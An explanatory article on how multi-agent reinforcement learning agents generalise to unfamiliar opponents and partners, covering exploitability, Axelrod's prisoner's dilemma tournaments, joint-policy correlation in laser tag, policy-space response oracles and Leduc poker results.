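# How agents trained against one population of opponents perform against agents trained differently

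## Training opponents and test opponents: the terms and the basic measures

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, to act in settings such as board games, team sports or traffic, where there are other decision-makers. Each agent repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and it learns by adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The other agents in the game are its co-players, which are called opponents if their interests conflict with its own and partners if their interests coincide.

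An agent's score depends on what its co-players do, so a policy can be scored only against particular co-players. After training, an agent may meet co-players that behave quite differently from those it learned with, and its score can then fall a long way or rise.

Agents very often train with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, in which both sides used one shared function to judge positions and updated it as they played. In the simplest version, every player runs the newest copy of the policy. A common variant also uses stored earlier copies. For example, the agents that reached superhuman level in the video game Dota 2 played 80% of their training games against their current selves and 20% against past ones. The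 term is also used more loosely for separate policies that learn side by side with the same algorithm, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) distinguishes from training against one's own copies. Self-play here includes both.

In cross-play, a trained agent plays with agents from a different training run or method instead of those it trained with. Agents from two runs can play badly together even if the runs differ only in the seed, the number that starts a run's random choices. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained together can overfit to one another, fitting each other's habits so closely that they play worse with other agents. They proposed a measure of this effect called joint-policy correlation.

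Unfamiliar co-players are just one way that the conditions an agent faces in use can differ from those in training. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) list others, such as changes in the number of agents or their objectives. They ask that an evaluation state what changes, when it changes, how much the agent may adapt and what counts as success. The simplest design keeps the agent's policy fixed and changes only the co-players.

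### Co-players as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning with a single agent usually models the world as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state s' follows with probability P(s'|s,a). A second player complicates this, because the next state now depends on that player's action b too, so the rules of the game have the form P(s'|s,a,b). But suppose the second player has a fixed policy ρ, which picks b in state s with probability ρ(b|s). Then its actions average out:

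P_ρ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b ρ(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b)

The expected reward averages in the same way. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) sets out this reduction and explains that, while the opponent's policy stays fixed, the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent learning is enough.

Their own test game shows the effect of changing the opponent. Two players compete for a ball on a grid of 6 by 9 squares, and if both step to the same square, the one with the ball loses it. If a learner has the ball and a free square ahead, and the training opponent steps into that square one time in ten, moving forward loses the ball with probability 0.1. Against an opponent that does so nine times in ten, the same action in the same state loses it with probability 0.9. The rules P(s'|s,a,b) have not changed, but what the agent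 learned about the consequences of moving forward is now wrong because it was knowledge of P_ρ.

A new opponent also changes which states come up at all. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) defines a quantity for this, the state visitation:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

Here s_t is the state at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives early steps more weight. Pr(s_t = s) depends on every player's policy, so replacing one player shifts d even if the agent plays exactly as before. In the soccer game, for example, a player that moved at random had games averaging 10.46 steps against an attacking opponent and 81.70 steps against a purely defensive one. An agent trained on the short games has presumably had little experience of long ones.

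The reduction to a single-player problem requires co-players with fixed policies. In self-play the co-players are also learning, so P_ρ changes throughout training, which is one reason learning among other learners is less stable than learning alone. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, an opponent can use the same reduction. As *Adversarial Policies* (2019) shows, the opponent then faces a single-player problem, so standard methods can train an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat that policy.

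### The score against a population

Most tests use more than one co-player. Let μ_j be the share of co-player j in the population, and u(π, j) the expected payoff of policy π when it plays j. The score of π against the population is the weighted average

S(π; μ) = Σ_j μ_j u(π, j)

Each opponent j makes up a share μ_j of the training population and a share μ'_j of the test population. Between training and test, agent π's score changes by Σ_j (μ'_j − μ_j) u(π, j), where u(π, j) is its payoff against opponent j. The score can therefore fall sharply even if the agent does as well against each opponent as it did before.

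In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In one population, 60% of players always choose rock, 30% always choose paper and 10% always choose scissors. In another, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, respectively.

| Policy | Score against 60% rock, 30% paper, 10% scissors | Score against 10% rock, 30% paper, 60% scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −0.2 | 0.3 |
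| Always paper | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always scissors | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a game in the first population and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 in the second. The payoff falls because half the population has moved from a type that paper beats to a type that beats paper. Paper also goes from the best of the policies to the worst.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same game to test agents against 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s, some of them weak on purpose. Each match lasts 1,000 throws against one program drawn uniformly at random, so an agent has time to work out which one it is facing. On average, always playing rock scores −610 per match, uniform random play scores 0, and Greenberg, the best of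 the 43 programs, scores 288.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response to a given set of co-players is a policy that earns the most against them. Against the rock-heavy population, the best response is to always play paper. There can be many best responses, and against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every policy is one, since they all earn 0. Training only against such an opponent therefore favors no policy over another. The agent may end up always playing rock and then lose every game to an opponent that always plays paper. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) warn of a similar problem in larger zero-sum games, where a policy trained as a response to equilibrium play may not generalize to parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches.

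An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly at random.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard in the worst case. It is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against the policy than it would in equilibrium play. Uniform play has exploitability 0, and always playing paper has exploitability 1, the maximum. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has exploitability 0.5. The best response to this player is to always play paper, which is twice as exploitable.

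In larger games nobody can search all possible opponents, so reported exploitability is an estimate, usually too low, and a low figure may only mean that the search was weak. Lanctot and colleagues first estimated it for 43 programs by taking each one's worst result against any of the others, which averaged 316 points per match. They then trained eight learning agents against each program separately and kept the most successful, which raised the average to 420.

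### The zero-sum guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play brings real protection. Such a game, if it is finite, has a value v, the expected payoff to the first player when both play an equilibrium. (In rock-paper-scissors v is 0.) Suppose the first player uses an equilibrium policy π*. The opponent's best reply earns the opponent −v, since in equilibrium no change of policy brings it more. Whatever policy ρ it actually uses, it gets −v or less, and because the payoffs sum to zero the first player gets v or more:

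u(π*, ρ) ≥ v for every ρ, and therefore S(π*; μ) ≥ v for every population μ

The argument does not depend on how the opponents were trained, whether through self-play, from human records or by a deliberate search for weaknesses.

If a policy only approximates an equilibrium, its worst-case expected payoff drops by its exploitability, from v to v − expl(π). Trained networks are approximations of this kind, and self-play alone does not ensure a good approximation.

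The floor can also be a poor score. Against the rock-heavy population, uniform play earns 0, while always playing paper earns 0.5. On the 43-program benchmark, Lanctot and colleagues tested Regularized Nash Dynamics, an algorithm designed to approach equilibrium, and it scored close to random play. It was hard to beat but could not profit from weak opponents. Someone who knows the test population and expects it to stay the same has good reason to give up some safety for a higher score.

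With shared payoffs the guarantee fails because a co-player's mistake no longer benefits anyone. Albrecht and colleagues use a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. One training run may arrive at A and another at B. Agents from either run score perfectly in self-play, but an agent from one run earns 0 with an agent from the other. Neither has learned anything false about the game, but they follow different conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work only if all players share them. A policy that flips a coin earns 5 on average with any partner, so there is still a floor on the average payoff, at half of what a matched pair earns.

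The guarantee fails with three players, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. In one such game, three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, since anyone who switches alone loses 2. But if one player trained on heads plays with two trained on tails, that player loses 2 every round, despite using a policy that belongs to an equilibrium. Equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who changes policy alone. This covers every change a single opponent could make, but two opponents may both differ from those met in training, even without coordinating.

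Lanctot and colleagues write that many-player games such as the board game Diplomacy have no clear definition of an optimal strategy, and that testing against a population may be the only satisfying way to judge an agent in them.

### Three causes of a lower score

When an agent scores lower against new opponents than it did in training, the drop can have any of three causes, so the drop alone does not show that the agent failed to generalise.

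- **Unfamiliar states.** The new opponents steer play into situations that seldom or never arose in training, where nothing has corrected the agent's choices.
- **A policy fitted to old habits.** The situations are familiar, but the agent's actions in them were right only against what its former opponents did next. Always playing paper is the pure case.
- **Stronger opponents.** The new opponents give less away, and any agent would score lower against them.

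A reference agent helps isolate the effect of stronger opponents. It plays the same test opponents as the agent under test and is known to do well against them, ideally because it trained on them. For example, the rule-based opponent in the soccer experiment by He and colleagues has an offensive and a defensive mode. They trained one agent against each mode alone and a third against a random alternation of the two, then scored all three against each mode, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

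| Agent trained against | Average score against offensive opponent | Average score against defensive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Defensive only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Both, alternating at random | 0.811 | 0.498 |

The agent trained on the offensive opponent drops from 0.897 to 0.480 when it meets the defensive one. Most of this drop occurs because the defensive opponent is harder to score against, not because the agent overfitted. Even an agent trained specifically against the defensive opponent reaches only 0.504. The difference between the two specialists, each measured against its own training opponent, accounts for 0.393 of the 0.417 drop. The remaining 0.024 is the gap between the first agent and the defensive specialist when both face the defensive opponent.

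The result is the opposite when the agent trained on the defensive opponent plays the offensive one. Its score falls from 0.504 to −0.272, a drop of 0.776. A specialist scores 0.897 against the offensive opponent, so the agent's shortfall is 1.169. The shortfall is larger than the drop because the offensive opponent is easier to beat. A higher score also doesn't always mean a smaller shortfall. The agent trained on both modes scores 0.811 against the offensive opponent, 0.086 short of the specialist, and 0.498 against the defensive opponent, only 0.006 short.

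In the rock-paper-scissors example, paper's score fell by 1.0 between the two populations. The best possible score fell from 0.5 to 0.3, so 0.2 of the loss is because less can be won against the second population, and the other 0.8 is due to the agent's own policy.

The comparison depends on a well-trained reference agent. If the reference agent is badly trained, its score will be too low and the agent under test will look sound when it may not be. The comparison also can't show how much of the shortfall comes from unfamiliar states and how much comes from a policy fitted to the training opponents' habits. A single throw of rock-paper-scissors has only one state, so the whole 0.8 shortfall must come from the fitted policy. In longer games, separating the two causes takes a further experiment.

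The 43-program benchmark offers a partial one. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games among 30 programs to predict a program's next throw from the match history, then tested it on programs it had not seen. When both players came from the training set, it was right 69.1% of the time. Accuracy in predicting a known program fell only to 67.4% when its opponent was unknown, although the histories then included the unknown program's moves. Accuracy in predicting an unknown program was 57.8%, even when its opponent was known. An unfamiliar program to predict therefore reduced accuracy much more than an unfamiliar opponent did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the network was a predictor rather than a playing agent, and an unknown program also produces unfamiliar histories.

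The same paper measured the loss in points. An agent that trained on all 43 programs scored about 220 per match against them. Agents that trained on 33 and played only the other 10, the held-out co-players, scored 120 to 130, averaged over 50 different choices of the 10. With so many choices, the held-out programs are unlikely to have been simply harder, so most of the 90 to 100 point gap should come from one form of unfamiliarity or the other. Training the network to also name the program it was facing raised its average score by roughly 11 to 16 points at the stages of training that the researchers compared.

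## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments: the mix of entrants decides the ranking

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single round, a player earns more points by defecting whatever the other player does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

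Since 1979, researchers have compared policies for the prisoner's dilemma, usually called strategies, by running tournaments between computer programs. The programs in the early tournaments did not learn, and each followed a fixed policy that its author had written with some expectation of what others would submit. Because such a program stays the same from one tournament to the next, any change in its rank when the other entrants change must be due to those entrants.

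### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the first tournament and reported it in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). The 14 entries came mainly from experts in game theory whom he had recruited. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each.

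Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its co-player's previous move. It can never outscore a co-player, because it never defects first and can at best even the score after the co-player defects. It won on total points by reaching long stretches of cooperation with many different co-players.

Axelrod then ran a second tournament, with 62 entrants who knew the results of the first, and described it in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). This time the entrants did not know how long matches would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final rounds. Tit-for-tat won again. According to Axelrod, it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

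The first tournament's result shaped the field for the second, so tit-for-tat's second win was not fully independent confirmation. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with programs like it. The researchers got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different random seed could easily have produced a different winner in 1980.

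Nobody can repeat the first tournament in this way because its code is lost. In one modern reconstruction, described on the blog Un peu de math, a program by Bernard Grofman came first instead.

### Two programs decided the first result

The scores of the first tournament do survive, pairing by pairing. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used them to argue that tit-for-tat's victory depended on the design of the tournament. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.)

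Eight of the programs were nice, and they took the top eight places. Each scored between 4,789 and 4,794 points in total over its eight matches within this group, so their order depended on the other seven programs. It depended largely on two of these, by Graaskamp and Downing, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". The last column below leaves those two out and averages the remaining 13 scores. Apart from tit-for-tat, the programs are listed under their authors' names, as in the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments*.

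| Program | Average, full field | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average without those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 511 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 | 507 |
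| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 506 |

Tit-for-tat was the only nice program that cooperated with both kingmakers almost throughout. Without them, it drops from first place to eighth, although it plays the same way against everyone else.

Rapoport and his co-authors instead changed the format: they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, sent the winner of each group to a final, and worked out the results from the original scores. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8%.

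The finals usually matched nice programs against each other, and the margins were tiny. When tit-for-tat met either of those two programs, it earned 595 points and they earned 600, as would happen if they defected in the last two of 200 rounds. The re-analysis is good evidence that first place was fragile, but it does little to show that the new winners play better in general.

Ranking programs by matches won instead of points changes the order even more. Tit-for-tat won no matches and came last. Across all 15 programs, the rankings by points and by wins were essentially unrelated (correlation −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more of their opponents tended to score fewer points.

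Counting wins is arguably unfair to the entrants, who wrote their programs to collect points and had not agreed to be judged by wins. Rapoport and colleagues reply that most of the programs, judging by their descriptions, seem to have been built to beat the co-player anyway. The objection is weaker for the table above, which keeps the same scoring rule and leaves out only two entrants.

### A ranking reversed by the population mix

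Three simple policies can show how the mix of entrants decides the ranking. Suppose every match lasts ten rounds, and the population contains only players who always cooperate, players who always defect and players who use tit-for-tat. The row player's points in each match are as follows.

| Policy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
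| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

A defector that meets tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.

Let c, d and t be the shares of cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players. The score against the population is the weighted average defined in the previous section:

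S(always cooperate) = 30c + 30t

S(always defect) = 50c + 10d + 14t

S(tit-for-tat) = 30c + 9d + 30t

| Population | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2, d = 0.2, t = 0.6 | 25.8 | 24 | 20.4 |
| c = 0.6, d = 0.2, t = 0.2 | 25.8 | 24 | 34.8 |

Tit-for-tat falls from first to second while its own score stays at 25.8. It earns 30 from both cooperators and other tit-for-tat players, so its score doesn't change when cooperators replace tit-for-tat players. The defector's score rises sharply, because it earns 50 from a cooperator and only 14 from a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat now trails the best of the three policies by 9 points, which can't be seen from its score alone.

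Subtracting the defector's score from tit-for-tat's gives 16t − 20c − d. Tit-for-tat therefore beats always defecting when

16t > 20c + d

The inequality holds in the first population (9.6 > 4.2), so tit-for-tat outscores the defectors there, but it fails in the second, where 3.2 is less than 12.2. With defectors fixed at 20% of the population, tit-for-tat takes the lead when its share rises above 45%.

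The condition also depends on the length of the match, and for n rounds it becomes (2n − 4)t > 2nc + d. Matches in Axelrod's first tournament lasted 200 rounds, which gives 396t > 400c + d, so tit-for-tat needs to be only slightly more common than unconditional cooperation. With two rounds the left side is zero, so tit-for-tat can never come out ahead.

### Policies trained on a library of opponents

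If the mix of entrants decides which policy wins, a computer can search for a policy that suits a given mix. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of policies from the research literature and from volunteers, and trained new policies to earn the highest average score against more than 170 others.

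The researchers chose several templates, including lookup tables, small neural networks and finite-state machines (programs that move between a few internal states), and used an algorithm to fill in the details. The most successful lookup table takes six moves as input: the co-player's first two, the co-player's latest two and its own latest two. Each move is either cooperate or defect, so the table needs 2⁶ = 64 entries. Most templates were fitted with an evolutionary algorithm. By default, it scored 40 variants against the training opponents, kept the best 10, produced altered copies of them, and repeated this for 500 generations.

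The researchers ran a tournament among 176 policies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained policies took the top 11 places. The lookup table came first with 2.955 points per round, close to the 3 points that unbroken cooperation earns. It never defected first, but it exploited weaker policies that tried to defect. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

However, most of the test opponents had also been in the training field. The result shows that a search can find very good responses to a known population, but it is much weaker evidence of performance against opponents not seen in training.

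A second tournament added noise by giving each move a 5% chance of flipping to its opposite. The lookup table that had won without noise fell out of the top 15. DBS, a program its human designers had built to handle such errors, came first, and policies trained with noise came second and third. For two of the templates, the published scores allow a direct comparison of training with and without noise.

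| Policy | Points per round, no noise | Points per round, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| Finite-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network, trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |

All entrants score lower with noise because accidental defections break up cooperation, so the useful comparison is within each pair. Training with noise lowered the two policies' scores by 0.03 and 0.05 points a round in the noise-free tournament and raised them by 0.14 and 0.12 in the noisy one. Noise changes how co-players behave, since some never cooperate again after a defection or two, but it also garbles a policy's own moves, so adding it is not purely a change of co-players.

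The later work by Knight and colleagues comes closer to a test with new co-players. It combined the library with the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, for a field of 272. The same lookup table won, and 11 of the top 16 were trained policies. The trained policies therefore still did well, but Axelrod's programs made up less than a quarter of the field, and the rest came from the library.

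### Which properties win across many fields

Drawing many fields at random also reduces dependence on any one field. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) made about 11,400 random draws of 3 to 195 policies from the library. The policies in each draw played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which each round had some chance of being the last, and one with both noise and a random ending. The researchers expressed each policy's rank in a tournament as a fraction of the field, from 0 for first to 1 for last, and compared policies by their median rank.

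Ten of the 15 best policies in standard tournaments had been trained by Harper and colleagues. The top three had median ranks of about 0.01, meaning that about 1% of the field typically finished above them. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), gives tit-for-tat a median of 0.34, so about a third of the field typically finished above it.

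No policy came first in all four types of tournament. The finite-state machine trained with noise came closest, placing second or fourth in each. The researchers conclude that training with noise tends to produce policies that generalize better, while training under narrow conditions can produce winners that overfit.

They also revise Axelrod's advice. They find that successful policies are nice when there is no noise or matches are long, retaliate readily when matches are short, and are more generous when there is noise. Contrary to Axelrod, they find that complicated rules can do well and that it helps to be a little envious, meaning to sometimes try to earn more than the co-player. Successful policies also adapt to the population. Winners in most types of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Tit-for-tat gets close to this automatically by copying each opponent,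 which may explain its early success.

These are correlations, and some change direction with the setting. More cooperative policies tended to rank higher in standard tournaments but lower in noisy ones. The random draws also all come from one library, which includes the trained policies and many of the opponents they trained on. With random draws, the organiser no longer picks a particular field, but still decides what goes into the library and how widely to vary the conditions. When Glynatsi and Knight let the probability of a flipped move range from 0 to 1, a policy called Grumpy ranked first in noisy tournaments. A policy called MEM2 ranked first when the probability was below 0.5, and DBS ranked first in the 2024 version, where the probability was capped at 0.1.

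### What an average hides

In a round-robin tournament, every entrant counts equally in everyone else's average, so the population mix depends on what people happened to submit. In 2004, a team from Southampton University took advantage of this by entering 60 programs that could recognise one another and collude to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places. A large family of similar programs can have the same effect without colluding, since each copy adds weight to one kind of opponent.

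Ratings such as Elo, the system used in chess, also depend on the mix of entrants. Elo gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors. If they meet equally often, they should end up with about the same rating, so Elo would predict an even contest in each match, although one player is certain to win. Adding more rock players would raise paper's rating.

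Publishing the score of each pairing avoids much of this problem, because readers can then weight the opponents however they like. The table of pairing scores from Axelrod's first tournament made it possible to recalculate the ranking without the kingmakers 35 years later. In the three-policy example, the pairing scores show exactly when the leader changes, which no single average could show.

Reweighting can also test whether a result holds when the field changes. Axelrod analysed hypothetical alternative versions of his second tournament and judged the result robust. Knight and colleagues used the recorded pairings from their field of 272 to calculate the outcome of adding every possible set of one to four new policies to the original 63, about 79 million tournaments in all. Tit-for-tat won 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four, so it usually still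 won when the original entrants made up nearly the whole field.

Reweighting cannot include co-players that nobody has tested. Borufsen's program did best of Axelrod's original entrants in the full field of 272, finishing 16th.

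## Laser tag: agents from separate training runs meet

Unlike Axelrod's fixed programs, learning agents can turn out differently each time the same training is run. To measure how much this matters, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs.

### The games and the matrix of pairings

In their main game, laser tag, two agents move around a small grid with walls. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. A match lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step an agent turns, moves, stays put or fires a beam of light straight ahead. An agent that takes two hits goes back to a starting point, and the agent that tagged it earns 1 point. The tagged agent loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum and both agents can score well in the same match.

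Two other games use the same kind of grid but have no tagging. In gathering, the agents collect apples, which reappear at a fixed rate and are worth 1 point each. In pathfinding, each agent has its own destination, and each earns a point once both have arrived.

Each agent trained by independent learning, treating the other as part of its environment. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The researchers then paired every player 1 with every player 2, ran 100 matches per pair and averaged the two players' combined points. The results form a square matrix, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and pairs from different runs in the other cells. Five runs, for example, would give 5 pairs that trained together and 20 that trained apart.

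Joint-policy correlation compares the two groups. If D̄ is the mean score on the diagonal and Ō the mean score off it, the average proportional loss is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

On the smallest laser tag map, agents' combined score falls from 30.44 with the partners they trained with to 20.03 with partners from a separate training run, a loss of about a third ((30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342).

| Game and map | Trained together (D̄) | Trained apart (Ō) | Published loss (R₋) |
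|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The printed means for small3 give a loss of 60.7%, so one of the figures in that row must be slightly off.)

Stronger opponents cannot explain these losses. Every policy appears once on the diagonal and as often off it as every other policy, so the two averages cover the same players and differ only in who plays whom.

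The loss grew with the size of the map. Lanctot and colleagues connect this to how much the agents can see, which is almost everything on small2 and less on larger maps. An agent that cannot see its co-player has to rely on where co-players usually go, which it has learned from only one co-player. The researchers suggest that gathering and pathfinding did not have this problem because those games require no coordination. Pathfinding also shows that a shared reward alone doesn't produce the loss, since it rewards both agents only when both succeed, yet swapping partners reduced their rewards very little. For the loss to occur, the best action also has to depend on what the other agent does.

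The measure adds the two players' points together, so it can't show which of them did worse. It also doesn't distinguish agents that have become bad at tagging from agents that rarely run into each other.

### Policy-space response oracles

If agents overfit because they only ever meet one co-player, an obvious remedy is to train them against several. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general method for this, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It builds up a collection of policies for each player in a loop:

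1. Start with one policy per player, which acts at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. In each match, draw the co-player's policy from its mixture and keep it fixed. The result is an approximate best response to the mixture.
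5. Add the new policies to the collection, play the missing combinations to fill in the larger table, and return to step 3.

Suppose the loop is applied to rock-paper-scissors, and the collection starts with always playing rock. The best response is always playing paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium mixture for the table of these two policies puts all its weight on paper, and the next best response is always playing scissors. The table now holds all three policies, and its equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. No new policy can gain against that mixture, so the loop has found the equilibrium of the full game. It had to list every pure policy first, which would be impractical in a large game. The hope is that a modest number of well-chosen policies will be enough.

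Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in how they compute the mixture.

| Mixture over the co-player's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the policy still in training | Independent learning |
| All weight on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| Equal weight on all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table, with two players | Double oracle |

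Each choice has a weakness. Fictitious play ignores how good the stored policies are. Double oracle trains only against equilibrium mixtures, so in games with several equilibria it can overfit to one of them. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues favoured strong policies but guaranteed every policy some weight. One of their rules for doing so starts from replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary theory. Let x and y be the two players' mixtures and A the first player's payoff table. The weight x_k of the first player's policy k then changes at the rate

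dx_k/dt = x_k [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy]

The first term in the brackets is the payoff of policy k against the co-player's mixture, and the second is the average payoff of the player's mixture. Policies with above-average payoffs gain weight. After each update, the rule adjusts the weights so that none is below γ/(K+1), where K+1 is the number of policies and γ sets how much exploration to force. With γ = 0.4 and 20 policies, each would keep a probability of at least 0.02.

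### Deep cognitive hierarchies

PSRO takes a lot of computation because every new policy learns from scratch and the payoff table has K^n entries for n players with K policies each. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used a parallel version, called deep cognitive hierarchies, for their laser tag experiments. The name comes from a behavioural economics model in which people at each level of reasoning respond to a mixture of people at lower levels.

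The number of levels is set in advance, and level 0 acts at random. A separate process trains the policy for each player and level, and all the processes run in parallel. Each one periodically saves its policy and mixture to a shared disk and loads recent copies of the others at its own level and below. It estimates its mixture from the matches it plays, so no process needs the full payoff table. This method loses some accuracy because the copies are always slightly out of date.

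The table below gives the results with ten levels. The last two columns compare the scores with those of independent learning.

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained apart | Published loss | Change, together | Change, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | −7% | +33% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% | +17% | +159% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | −7% | +178% |
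| Gathering | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% | −5% | −6% |
| Pathfinding | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 | −17% | −14% |

(The small3 row is again inconsistent, as its means give a loss of 13.1%.)

The losses from swapping partners shrank on all three laser tag maps, mostly because scores with unfamiliar partners rose. Scores with familiar partners fell by about 7% on two of the maps and rose on the third. In gathering and pathfinding, where swapping partners had hardly mattered, agents trained with the hierarchy scored lower with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

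On small4, the hierarchy lowers the score by 1.43 points with a familiar partner and raises it by 10.19 with an unfamiliar one, so it gives the higher average unless more than about 88% of matches are with familiar partners. On small2, the threshold is about 75%.

Some of the improvement comes from combining policies. In these tests each agent played its whole mixture. When it played only its top-level policy, the loss was 14.7% on small2 and 27.0% on small3, both clearly worse than with the mixture, and 11.8% on small4, which was slightly better. On small4, increasing the number of levels from three to five reduced the loss from 24.6% to 15.6%, but increasing it to ten reduced the loss only to 15.0%.

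### Safer play or higher winnings in Leduc poker

Laser tag has no known equilibrium to compare against, so Lanctot and colleagues also tested their methods on Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. The deck has six cards, with a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player gets one private card and there is a round of betting, then one shared card is revealed and a second round follows.

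They compared PSRO and the hierarchies with neural fictitious self-play, which trains best responses to the opponent's average past play and uses a second network to learn that average. They measured exploitability, summed over the players, and winnings against three fixed opponents. The first opponent played at random. The second used a strategy from 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to compute near-equilibrium poker play. The third used the same strategy but always took its most likely action.

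PSRO and the hierarchies at first became less exploitable faster than neural fictitious self-play, but they then levelled off and ended up easier to exploit. However, they won more against the fixed opponents. The researchers think neural fictitious self-play was harder to exploit in the end because it averages its behaviour at each decision, which gives precise probabilities even late in a hand, while PSRO only mixes whole policies. They think PSRO's policies are better at spotting weak play during a hand and adjusting to it because they trained specifically to beat a range of imperfect opponents.

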